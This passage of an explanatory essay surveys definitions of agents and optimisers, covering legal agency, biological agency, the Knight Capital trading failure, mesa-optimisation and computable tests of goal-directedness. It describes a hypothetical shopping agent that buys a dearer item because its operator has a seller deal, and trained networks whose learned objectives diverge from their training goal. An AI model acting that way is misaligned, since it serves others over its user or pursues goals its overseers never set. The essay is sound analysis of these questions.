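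The distinction is harder to apply when the goal is very broad. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) considers a user who gives an AI agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent would have to decide what to sell, whom to buy it from and how to advertise it. If it haggled with a supplier, an observer might reasonably call the haggling the agent's own idea. In Luck and d'Inverno's terms, the agent would still be serving the goal the user gave it unless it began to pursue something that did not help it make the $1 million.

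Finally, a program may be hard to stop. Even the simplest daemon is hard to stop if a supervisor process keeps restarting it. Franklin and Graesser classed computer viruses as software agents, and noted that a user may be unable to recall an agent that moves around the internet. A virus that copies itself by one fixed routine does not choose its methods or goals, but removing it from a million computers may take years.

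Separating these senses helps in assessing a 2012 claim that an independent agent, unlike a daemon, must think up new optimisations. The system administrator who made the claim also called ordinary scripts and daemons agents, so the condition applies only to independent ones. The claim is close to true by definition if independence means inventing new methods, but it looks false if choosing subgoals is enough. For example, a program that keeps a company's website running might work out which problem to deal with next and when the site is healthy enough to leave alone, but fix each problem with one of fifty standard repairs from a manual. Plenty of human employees work this way, and nobody doubts that they are agents. A defender of the claim could say that choosing a new order for the repairs is itself a small optimisation, but then the condition would exclude very few programs that anyone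 might call independent.

### Agents in law

In law, an agent exists to serve somebody else's goals. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) quotes the definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of US agency law. One person, the principal, agrees that another, the agent, will act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control", and the agent consents.

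Legal agents still have much choice about methods. In one of Riedl and Desai's examples, a principal tells an agent to send a document overnight, spend at most $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. The agent finds one service for $95 and another for $75. If the cheaper one has recently been unreliable, choosing the $95 service is probably reasonable, and the agent has implied authority to do so, even though the principal never mentioned either company. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and may have to pay the extra $50.

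Legal agents have much less freedom to choose their goals. An agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 who finds them for $9,000 may not keep the difference, because agents owe their principals loyalty. A legal agent who used the principal's money to pursue private goals would violate that duty, whereas Luck and d'Inverno would call a program that generated its own goals more autonomous.

Programs do not fit the legal definition well because they can't consent, and courts can't make them pay damages or send them to prison. Riedl and Desai use the law mainly as a source of questions that software designers have neglected, and the most useful of these is about loyalty. They imagine a user who asks a shopping agent for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The agent has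 followed the user's instruction and has no goals of its own, yet it has served someone other than the user. The five kinds of independence don't capture this because they describe how much a program decides, not who benefits. Kolt also asks how often, if at all, an agent given the $1 million task must tell the user what it is doing or ask for consent.

### Goals of one's own

Some biologists and philosophers object to calling a thermostat an agent because its survival doesn't depend on how well it does its job. A thermostat set to 20 degrees that lets the room fall to 10 has failed the occupant, but it will last just as long in a cold room, whereas a bacterium that fails to find food dies.

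*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) bases its definition on this difference. An agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, without an observer having to draw the boundary. It must also be the active source of some of its interactions with the environment, and it must regulate those interactions by its own norms, by which it can succeed or fail.

They test these conditions on several cases. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of their tremor, but the tremor follows no norm, so it isn't an action. A kitten needs to stay warm, but when its mother's body warms it, the mother is the source of the warmth, so the kitten isn't acting. A bacterium swimming towards food meets all three conditions.

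Being an active source turned out to be the hardest condition to state. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird uses the wind's. Nor can controlling most of the motion, since a diver and someone who slips off a cliff fall in almost the same way. Barandiaran and colleagues settled on a weaker condition, which in simplified notation is:

```
dS/dt = F(S, E, p)
dE/dt = G(S, E, p)
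Δp = H(S)
```

*S* is the state of the system, *E* is the state of the environment, and *p* stands for some of the conditions under which they affect each other. In the first two lines, the system and the environment each change in a way that depends on both. The third line adds an asymmetry, because at certain times the system's state changes *p*, which the environment does not typically do. The diver's legs push off, changing *p* from standing on rock to falling through air, and gravity then pulls the diver down. A thermostat arguably meets this condition, because it changes whether the boiler heats the room. It fails the other two, since it neither produces nor repairs itself and the occupant chose the 20-degree target.

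In their final definition, an agent is a network of processes that keep one another going and would run down if separated. The network also adjusts its interactions with the environment in ways that help maintain the network. Living things that have to regulate their surroundings qualify, but the definition does not require an agent to be alive. Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo and Alvaro Moreno, whose work they draw on, tied the simplest agents more closely to chemistry. Their example is a cell that pumps charged particles through its membrane to keep its internal concentrations within survivable limits.

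López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, agree that a thermostat's function comes from its user or designer and an organism's from within, but they criticise both approaches. They argue that Moreno's later work with Matteo Mossio risks treating agency as something that comes with life, without explaining it. They group Barandiaran and colleagues with writers who identify agency with keeping oneself stable, and object that flames, hurricanes and thermostats also return to a steady state. The thermostat is a poor counterexample, because the 2009 conditions exclude it. A flame is a better one, since its heat draws in the air that keeps it burning, though it is debatable whether a flame regulates anything. López-Díaz and Gershenson would also require the system to adjust its behaviour in anticipation of possible futures.

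An obvious objection from someone who manages software is that this standard makes the word "agent" useless. None of the six programs maintains itself, so by this standard a coding agent working alone overnight is no more an agent than a pocket calculator. Even two daemons that restart each other after crashes would only imitate the required network, because people supply the computer, electricity and code, and restarting doesn't regulate the daemons' interactions with the outside world. Yet an administrator deciding which programs may delete files needs a word that distinguishes the coding agent from the calculator.

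The reply shows that engineers need another definition, but not that the biological one is wrong. The biological definition addresses a different question, whether anything matters to the system itself. Someone who says that a backup daemon "wants" to protect files is attributing the administrator's goal to it, and Barandiaran and colleagues explain precisely what the daemon lacks. But a program can do a great deal of damage whether it has someone else's goal or none.

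### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Many high-frequency trading programs make money by offering to buy and sell the same share. A program might offer to buy at $10.00 and sell at $10.02, earning the firm two cents on each share it both buys and sells. After buying 500 shares, the program lowers both prices by a cent, which makes its next trade more likely to be a sale. It also has to cancel its offers as soon as the market moves, or faster traders will take advantage of the old prices. The firm's staff set the price gap and the limit on holdings in advance.

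Less than three months after Karnofsky's post, a simpler program nearly destroyed the company that ran it. Knight Capital was a US brokerage that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its program, SMARS, took a large "parent" order from another part of Knight's system and sent smaller "child" orders to stock exchanges and other markets until it had filled the parent. It did not decide what to invest in. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, explains what went wrong.

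SMARS still contained code for a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Part of that code counted the shares bought or sold and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and never tested whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the yes-or-no setting that had switched it on. A technician then failed to copy the new code to one of eight servers. Knight didn't require anyone else to check the work, and nobody noticed.

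On the morning of August 1, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth read the reused setting, started Power Peg, and kept sending child orders without counting how many had already gone through. From 212 customer orders, SMARS produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost over $460 million. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading.

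SMARS had very little independence. It acted without a prompt, but it could not choose its goals or subgoals, and the faulty code followed its instructions exactly. By Franklin and Graesser's definition, the fault even made SMARS less of an agent, because the program could no longer sense the most important result of its own actions. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS, so it kept sending orders.

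Knight's staff had chances to stop it. From about 8 a.m., an internal system sent 97 emails containing "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and employees generally did not read them. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to anything that could block further orders. The monitoring screen depended on people to watch it, did not display the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. While SMARS was still trading, the staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

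Knight could have disconnected SMARS from the market, but the SEC found that the company had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do so. Knight had also learned little from a smaller failure the previous October, when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to set prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC held Knight responsible for not controlling its software, and in October 2013 it announced that the company would pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

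## Optimisers, regulators and things that were merely optimised

An optimiser searches among candidates for one that scores well on an objective function. Knight Capital's faulty code was not an optimiser, because it never compared one order with another.

### Fifteen times x

Suppose a compiler needs instructions that multiply a number x by 15. Processors store numbers in binary, where shifting every digit one place to the left doubles the number, much as adding a zero to a decimal number multiplies it by ten. On this processor a multiplication takes four cycles, or ticks of the clock, while a shift, an addition or a subtraction takes one. The compiler compares four candidates:

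| Instructions | Result | Cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply x by 15 | 15x | 4 |
| Shift x by one, two and three places, then add all three results to x | 2x + 4x + 8x + x = 15x | 6 |
| Shift x by four places, then subtract x | 16x − x = 15x | 2 |
| Shift x by four places | 16x | 1 |

The last candidate is the fastest, but it gives the wrong answer, so the compiler has to rule it out before comparing speeds. Of the other three, the one that uses a shift and a subtraction is the fastest. On a processor that multiplies in one cycle, the same search would choose the plain multiplication.

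Suppose an engineer does this comparison once, on paper, and gives another compiler a fixed rule to replace any multiplication by 15 with a shift and a subtraction. Both compilers produce the same instructions, but the one with the rule never compares alternatives, because the engineer already did. On the processor with fast multiplication, it will keep producing slower code until somebody changes the rule.

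Many transformations in real compilers are fixed rules. For example, a compiler that replaces 60 × 60 × 24 with 86,400 doesn't first score other ways of writing the number. Despite its name, an optimising compiler is an optimiser only where it compares alternatives.

### Bottle caps and livers

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) made this difference central to their definition of an optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They define an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on how a system works inside, so its behaviour alone can't show whether it is an optimiser. In their example, a designer searched for a bottle cap shape that would keep water in the bottle, but the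 cap itself doesn't search for anything.

Daniel Filan had already used the bottle cap as an objection to another kind of definition, under which a system optimises for something if there is more of that thing than there would be without the system, or with a randomly scrambled one in its place. Water stays in a bottle much better with a cap than without one, so by this test the cap is an optimiser. His other example was the human liver. People can't earn money without a working liver, so the test would make the liver an optimiser of its owner's bank balance.

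The same test can also miss real optimisers, as Filan later pointed out in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. The name comes from thought experiments about moral responsibility in which a person would have done the same thing anyway. For example, a company might run two identical route planners, with the spare taking over if the main one fails. Removing the main planner would not change the routes drivers receive, even though it is the one searching for them.

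It doesn't help either to ask which objective a system's behaviour maximises, because there always is one. Hubinger and colleagues noted that an observer can give any object a score of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else. Even a bottle cap gets a perfect score this way, so the score gives no information about the object.

### Trying options and living with them

Abram Demski thought this definition left out too much. In *Selection vs Control*, a reply to Hubinger and colleagues, Demski divided optimisation into two kinds. A selection process can try any candidate, get feedback and discard it, because only the final output matters. A controller, or regulator, gets only one path through the world and can't go back to try another. Demski's main example was a heat-seeking missile, which has to correct its course as it flies.

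A route planner can score the motorway, reject it and recommend the ring road without using any petrol, but a car that has driven 20 kilometres along the motorway can't undo the trip. Similarly, a trading firm can test a thousand strategies on last year's prices and keep the best one, but when its program trades for real, every order costs money and may change the price of the next.

Whether earlier choices affect later ones doesn't reliably separate selection from control. Demski's counterexample was choosing among several slot machines with unknown odds. Pulling one lever doesn't change the odds on any machine, but the player keeps every win and pays for every loss. Demski still counted this as control, because each choice matters for its own sake as well as for the information it provides. Evolution is a counterexample to another suggestion, that selection happens before the result matters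 and control happens while it matters, since evolution is clearly a kind of selection but takes place among animals that are already living and dying. Demski ended the essay still somewhat confused about where the line was, and suggested that selection and control might be two ways of analysing a system.

A chess program needs both kinds of analysis. It is a controller because it can't take back a move in a real game, but it chooses each move by searching through positions that never appear on the board. According to Demski, putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to make a very powerful controller. Such a search is limited by its model of the world, which is why the planner in the earlier traffic example could send every driver into a jam.

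A coding agent can sometimes search by trying options in the real world. It can try one repair, run the tests, restore the old files and try another, so it doesn't need to predict how each repair will turn out. This only works for actions it can reverse. Restoring the files won't undo a command that emails all of a company's customers, for example.

### Systems that return to the same place

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* proposes a definition that covers both kinds. An optimising system is one that tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so if disturbed on the way. The system includes both whatever is optimising and whatever it acts on. A ball in a valley qualifies because it rolls to the bottom from any point on the slopes, even if it is pushed on the way down.

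Flint also used a program that calculates the square root of two. It looks for a number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it works out the slope at its current estimate and moves downhill, a method called gradient descent. With a step size of 0.05, the rule is:

```
new x = x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2)
```

Starting from 1, the estimates are 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, and they settle at about 1.414. If someone changes the estimate to 2 while the program is running, the next step takes it to 1.2 and it climbs towards 1.414 again. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after such a change. Flint wrote that the program would recover from any change to the estimate, but its basin of attraction is smaller than that. From −1 the estimate goes to −1.414, and at exactly 0 it stays there because the slope is zero.

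The bottle cap fails this test because nothing brings a drop of water back in once it gets out. On the liver, Flint answered that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, and that it is a mistake to ask which organ is doing the optimising. He also thought optimisation comes in degrees. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom of the valley can lift it over a fence that would stop a rolling ball, so the valley and robot together can recover from more kinds of disturbance than the valley alone.

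A heated room with a thermostat passes this test. On a winter's day it returns to roughly 20 degrees whether it starts at 12 or 24, and does so again after someone opens a window for ten minutes. Turning the dial changes its target, while a valley's target is much harder to change. But Hubinger and colleagues would not call the thermostat an optimiser, because it never compares options.

The compiler gives nearly the opposite result. Suppose it goes down the table of instructions for 15x, storing the fastest correct candidate so far and its running time. After the first row, someone changes the stored time from 4 to 0. No later candidate can beat that, so the compiler outputs the slow multiplication. It has searched, but it can't recover from the disturbance. A compiler that makes repeated passes over a program until it finds nothing more to improve does better, because if someone undoes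 one of its improvements halfway through, the next pass can make it again.

In the comments, John Wentworth objected that some optimisation has no steps to disturb. A program can find the lowest point of (x − 3)² by working out the slope, 2(x − 3), and solving for where it equals zero. Flint replied that such methods are rare in practice and often have repeated steps hidden inside them, such as those used to compute the square root in the quadratic formula. Wentworth answered that those steps solve a smaller problem, not the original one.

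Another commenter defended the definition by considering only the piece of memory where the answer will go. Before the program runs, that memory could contain anything, and afterwards it contains the right answer, so a large set of states has led to a small one. Wentworth pointed out that this would make every deterministic program with an output an optimiser, and the commenter largely agreed. The compiler would then count as an optimiser, but so would a payroll program. The definition doesn't specify how much smaller the target has to be than the basin, or which parts of a computer an observer may disturb, and whether the compiler qualifies depends on those choices. They matter less for the thermostat, because the room's temperature is the obvious thing to disturb.

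### One optimiser producing another

The engineer who designs a searching compiler is an optimiser who has made another optimiser. In machine learning, a training program can also make an optimiser, without anyone intending it. Training usually works by gradient descent, as in the square root example, except that the program adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside a neural network and the score measures how well the network does its task. Sometimes the best-scoring network may be one that does its own search.

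Hubinger and colleagues called the training process the base optimiser. They called a trained network that is itself an optimiser a mesa-optimiser, using "mesa" as the opposite of "meta", and stressed that the term meant the whole network, not a smaller agent inside it. The training process scores networks on a base objective, while a mesa-optimiser scores its own options on a mesa-objective. Nobody wrote down the mesa-objective, and it only has to have produced good results during training.

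"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the hypothetical example of a network trained to find the door in a maze. If every door in training is red, a network that looks for doors and a network that looks for red things get the same score. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the network that looks for red things will navigate competently to the furniture. Seeing this happen wouldn't prove that the network was a mesa-optimiser, because a simple reflex to turn towards anything red could lead it to the same place.

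Hubinger and colleagues used evolution as their example from nature. Evolution selects animals for how well they pass on their genes, but it produced human brains, which can plan, and some people plan not to have children. The researchers offered this only as an analogy and didn't expect it to hold up under close scrutiny.

The idea is older than the name. Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Optimization daemons* described how a system under heavy optimisation pressure could turn into an optimiser, and also used evolution and brains as its example. *Mesa-Optimization*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, dates that article to about 2016 and links to a similar suggestion by Wei Dai from 2003. Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the term "daemon" because it had come out of discussions about humans and evolution, and they thought it made people imagine something too human. The term is also confusing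 for anyone who works with computers, where a daemon is a program that runs in the background and needn't search for anything.

### Learned search in real networks

In 2019 nobody had a clear example of a network that had learned to pursue a goal by searching. The best candidate so far is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied this network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. It learned the game from rewards alone, and nobody programmed a planning method into it.

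They found the network stores its plans in groups of internal values, each linked to a direction. A high value at a square means a box there will move in that direction. The network builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, a negative value spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, making room for another path. If two good paths remain, the stronger suppresses the weaker. Wiping the stored values in the 59 groups that held paths lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while wiping 37 other groups lowered it by 10.5%.

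Taufeeque and colleagues concluded that mesa-optimisers that act as agents do exist. Their network certainly has candidates and a way of choosing between them, but it is less clear that it has an explicit objective function. In training, it lost 0.1 points for every step, but the values it uses to compare paths don't depend on length. Short paths usually win only because they connect a box to a target sooner, and the researchers used this to make the network take the longer of two paths. So part of the network's apparent preference comes from the timing of the search, not from any score. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found signs of similar planning in a Sokoban network of a different design, which passes information through 24 blocks in sequence, without looping back.

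A search inside a neural network doesn't always determine what the network does. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studied the network on its own, reading off the move it would have chosen after each of its 15 layers. The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the winning move but the final output was a different move. The network was still looking ahead correctly in these puzzles, but its late layers favoured safe moves, and most of the solutions involved a sacrifice. When the researchers adjusted the network's internal values to weaken that preference, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

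Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a mesa-optimiser's own objective determines its behaviour once training is over. In Leela, a look-ahead process that resembles search and habits from training both influence the move, and the habits sometimes override the look-ahead. Someone who found the look-ahead and assumed it controlled the output would predict the wrong move in all 8,648 puzzles.

A network can also consider several options at once. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied another version of Leela in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. For each of the two leading moves, they listed the 100 internal features that affected it most. On average, only about 7% of the features on the combined list affected both moves. The network seems to weigh the two moves side by side, using mostly separate parts.

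There is less evidence of search inside language models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models from the Qwen-3 family the words "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", a model must already represent the word "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got such cases right, and it became less likely to do so when the researchers switched off the features for the coming word. The two smallest models always chose "a". When writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, even the large models seldom built the line around its last word, though they often represented a rhyme in advance. These models are much smaller than the ones in leading coding agents, and planning increased with size. The experiment is evidence of planning but not yet of search, because representing one coming word is different from comparing several.

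### Searching without acting, and acting without searching

A hospital could use a solver to draw up its nurses' shifts. The solver might score millions of possible rotas by how many shifts each leaves unfilled, and print the best one. If a nurse falls ill the next morning, the solver does nothing, because it has already finished running. A computer a thousand times faster would produce the rota sooner, but the solver still wouldn't respond to the nurse's absence.

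*Two senses of “optimizer”*, by Hubinger's co-author Joar Skalse, separates programs like the rota solver, which solve an optimisation problem, from systems that optimise their surroundings, as people do. The compiler belongs in the first group. It can search for hours for a faster version of a program, but it then writes its output and stops, and it has no goal for what happens to the program afterwards.

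The backup daemon, by contrast, regulates without optimising. If someone deletes last night's copy of the company accounts, the daemon finds the copy missing at two in the morning and makes a new one. This behaviour makes it an agent in the broad sense, although it never compares possible actions.

| Program | Searches among candidates | Corrects disturbances in the world |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | Yes, to the room's temperature |
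| Route planner | Yes | Only if a driver follows its advice |
| Backup daemon | No | Yes, to the stored copies |
| Compiler | In places | No |
| Trading program | Depends on the strategy | Yes, to the firm's holdings |
| Coding agent | Often, by testing repairs | Yes, during a task |

Search still expands what an agent can do. When a window is open, a thermostat can only keep the boiler running, because that is its one response to cold. A self-driving car that finds its road closed can search the map again and take a route that no engineer listed in advance.

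## Definitions of an agent that can be computed

Someone can predict where a self-driving car will turn next from its destination, without looking at its code. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. An observer assumes that a system has certain beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and goals would do. An observer who takes the physical stance instead predicts the system's behaviour from its materials and the laws of physics. On Dennett's view, people are justified in attributing goals to something when doing so helps them predict what it will do.

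A standing objection is that any behaviour fits some goal. A rock lying in a field, for example, is perfectly successful if its goal is to lie there. But such goals may not explain the behaviour. Supposing that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola. Adding that it also wants to follow a parabola would fix the prediction, but the goal would then only repeat what already follows from Newton's laws.

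So a usable test has to separate goals that help with prediction from goals invented afterwards to fit the behaviour. Since 2018, researchers have proposed at least three tests that a computer can run, and each deals with the objection differently.

### Agents against devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start from a record of a system's inputs and actions, and compare two kinds of explanation for it. A device explanation is a rule that gives an action for each input. An agent explanation names a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. Nobody picks the best-fitting explanation after seeing the record. Instead, each side averages the predictions of many explanations, using weights fixed in advance:

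```
M_d = sum over devices d of  w_d × P(actions | inputs, d)
M_g = sum over goals u of    w_u × P(actions | inputs, u)

P(agent | record) = M_g / (M_d + M_g)
```

`M_d` is the device mixture and `M_g` is the agent mixture, and the weights in each add up to 1. The last line is Bayes' rule with a prior probability of one half each for agent and device, so the priors cancel out.

The researchers tested this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and what was in the square ahead, which gave 24 possible situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. An agent had one of the balloons as its goal and took a shortest path to it, with some chance of a wrong move at each step. The table gives the negative log likelihood of each record, which is lower when a mixture predicted the moves better.

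| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Almost 0 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Reaching a balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 | 0.99999 |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

For the straight run, the device mixture gave the observed moves a probability of e^−18.16, or about one in 77 million, while the agent mixture gave them e^−11.31, or about one in 82,000. The second probability is 944 times the first, so the probability that the triangle is an agent is 944/945, or 0.999. The slow route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the balloon at its end was hard to reach by accident, so the goal still explained the moves much better than any simple reaction did.

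The formula gave the random moves a 0.92 probability of coming from a device. It divides all the probability between its two explanations, even when both are poor, so a high probability doesn't show that a device rule explains the moves well. Giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter every time would score 100 × ln 4, or 138.6, which is better than either mixture.

The result also depends on which explanations the researchers include. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. An agent mixture with one fixed goal scored 92.14 and the device mixture scored 64.49. Lower is better, so the triangle counted as a device. When the researchers allowed agents to change goals occasionally, the agent score fell to 30.30 and the same moves counted as an agent's.

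In this grid, "do exactly what the triangle did" isn't one of the four permitted goals, so the objection that any behaviour can be explained by some goal can't arise. For the general case, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving each explanation a weight that halves with every extra bit needed to write it down. A goal that lists every move is about as long as the record of the moves, so it gets almost no weight.

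A problem with this general version is that a programming language rich enough to describe every device can also describe a planning program with a goal inside it. Any agent can then be rewritten as a device whose description is longer by a fixed amount, however long the record. The researchers suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But the scheme doesn't count the time agents spend planning, so this penalty could make everything look like an agent. To offset this, they propose penalising goals more for their length, for example by doubling it, though it isn't clear why the right factor would be two.

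The thermostat is a borderline case because both kinds of explanation are so short. "Switch on below 19.5 and off above 20.5" is about as simple as "keep the room near 20 degrees", and they predict nearly the same behaviour. The record of what the thermostat does therefore changes the odds between them very little.

The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, can choose a strong move directly from the position on the board, without the search that AlphaGo normally adds. Its mechanical description is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words. Because the second description is so much shorter, the network looks like an agent even though it only reacts to the board. However, the short description predicts the network's next move only for an observer who can work out good moves, so a beginner would find both descriptions almost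 useless.

### Changing what the actions do

Orseau and colleagues judge a system only by what it did. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this can make an accident look like a purpose, as when a rock happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. They also point out that a system with a single yes-or-no choice already has a very short description, so naming its goal can't make that description shorter.

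"Discovering Agents" defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock stuck in a pipe, however, would be the same size if the pipe were wider. We might be able to make up a goal that fits everything the rock has done, but that goal would give us no reason to expect the rock to change when the pipe does.

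Kenton and colleagues illustrate the test with a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The mouse can set off left or right, but the floor is icy, and one time in four the mouse slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right nine times in ten and on the left otherwise. If the mouse sets off right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, which is 0.70. The table shows how the best choice changes with the chance of sliding and the chance that the cheese is on the right.

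| Conditions | Chance of cheese if it sets off right | If it sets off left |
|---|---|---|
| Slides the wrong way 1 time in 4, cheese usually right | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Slides the wrong way 1 time in 4, cheese usually left | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Slides the wrong way 3 times in 4, cheese usually right | 0.30 | 0.70 |

In the last row, a mouse that wants cheese should set off left and let the ice carry it right. An experimenter changes one condition at a time, gives the mouse enough trials to discover the change, and checks whether its rule changes too. Further experiments show what the mouse wants. If it stops adjusting to the ice once its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, its position mattered only as a means of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this procedure correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system. The most restrictive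 assumption concerns how decisions and goals are connected. It rules out some cases of interest, such as a person and a robot that share one goal, which the procedure would mistake for a single agent.

Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the thermostat's heater with a cooler. When the temperature falls to 19, the thermostat switches the cooler on, the room gets colder, and the thermostat leaves it on. The thermostat keeps the same rule although its action now has the opposite effect, so it isn't an agent on its own. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have reversed the rule. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most systems trained by reinforcement learning similarly, because the training process would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the finished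 policy usually can't change.

They consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. It is less clear that this makes the designers' adaptation the device's own. If it did, a bottle cap would share in its designer's agency, because the designer would have made it wider for a wider bottle. Considering the designers helps us work out what an unfamiliar device is for, but it doesn't help someone who is about to connect an old thermostat to new equipment and needs to know what it will do by itself.

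A few extra lines of code would let the thermostat pass the test without its designers. Suppose the program checks the temperature ten minutes after each time it switches the heater on, and reverses its rule if the reading has fallen three times in a row. The thermostat would then adapt if a cooler replaced the heater, but not if its sensor were moved to another room. Whether a system passes therefore depends on which changes the experimenter tries.

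This improved thermostat is also relevant to the 2012 claim that an independent agent must think up new optimisations. It adapts by choosing between two rules that a programmer wrote, and the mouse chooses between only two moves, so neither has to invent anything. If Kenton and colleagues are right about what an agent is, a system can be an agent without being inventive, and inventiveness can at most distinguish independent agents from other agents.

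*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) turns the definition into a three-part scale: how a system generates actions, how it represents their outcomes, and how it adapts. The paper gives a thermostat no credit for the second and third parts. A self-driving car represents how steering and braking affect its position, and adjusts to the conditions. Some robotic grippers go further and update their own policy after failed grasps. A language model without tools ranks below the car on outcomes, because the paper credits it only with correlations between prompts and responses, but it does adapt to earlier parts of a conversation. The scale measures freedom to choose means, so a system can rank high on it while serving a goal someone else set.

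A weakness of the causal test is that someone has to decide beforehand what counts as a change in how the world works. If the mouse can see the cheese on every trial, an experimenter could say that the mouse changes its rule when the cheese moves, or that it always follows the rule "go to the cheese". The procedure finds an agent only under the first description. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that every measurement of agency depends on choices of this sort, which they call a reference frame.

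### How much a goal improves the prediction

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, pointed out this weakness and proposed a measure that needs no such labels. It gives a score instead of a yes or no. The score is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming a goal, compared with guessing at random. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision among *n* actions, it is:

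```
MEG = max over β of  average [ ln P(action taken) − ln(1/n) ]

P(action) = exp(β × U(action)) / sum over all actions a of exp(β × U(a))
```

*U* is the expected utility of an action in the situation the system faces, and β represents how reliably the system picks actions with high utility. The system chooses at random when β is zero and almost always chooses the best action when β is large. The formula uses the β that best predicts the system's behaviour, so an unreliable agent can still get a positive score. For a series of decisions, the formula sums the gains from each decision.

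Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it eight times out of ten. Cheese has a utility of 1 and no cheese has a utility of −1. The best fit is β = ln 2, which predicts a move towards the cheese with probability 2/(2 + 0.5), or 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50. Random guessing would score ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum with two actions, and one that ignores the cheese has a MEG of 0.

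A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. The score therefore measures how strongly the cheese affects the mouse's behaviour, whether the mouse approaches or avoids it. MacDermott and colleagues mention that anyone who finds this odd can give avoidance a negative score.

The rock in the field gets 0 because it has only one possible action, and nothing can improve on a prediction that is already certain. This doesn't answer the standing objection for systems that have a choice, because any program that always responds in the same way to the same input would get the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly its own output. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by measuring goals about something other than the output, such as where the cheese ends up. If the actions can't affect that thing, the score is 0. They note that measuring a language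 model's goal-directedness towards its own text would therefore not be very informative.

Goals that are easy to achieve provide less evidence. In one experiment, a simulated agent followed the best policy for crossing a windy grid to a goal area beside a cliff. Its MEG was 37.8 with a goal area of one square, 16.8 with three squares and 18.9 with four, because more of the possible policies would have done well with a larger goal area. When an algorithm searched for the utility function that fitted best, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent was heading for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the real one predicted its route better.

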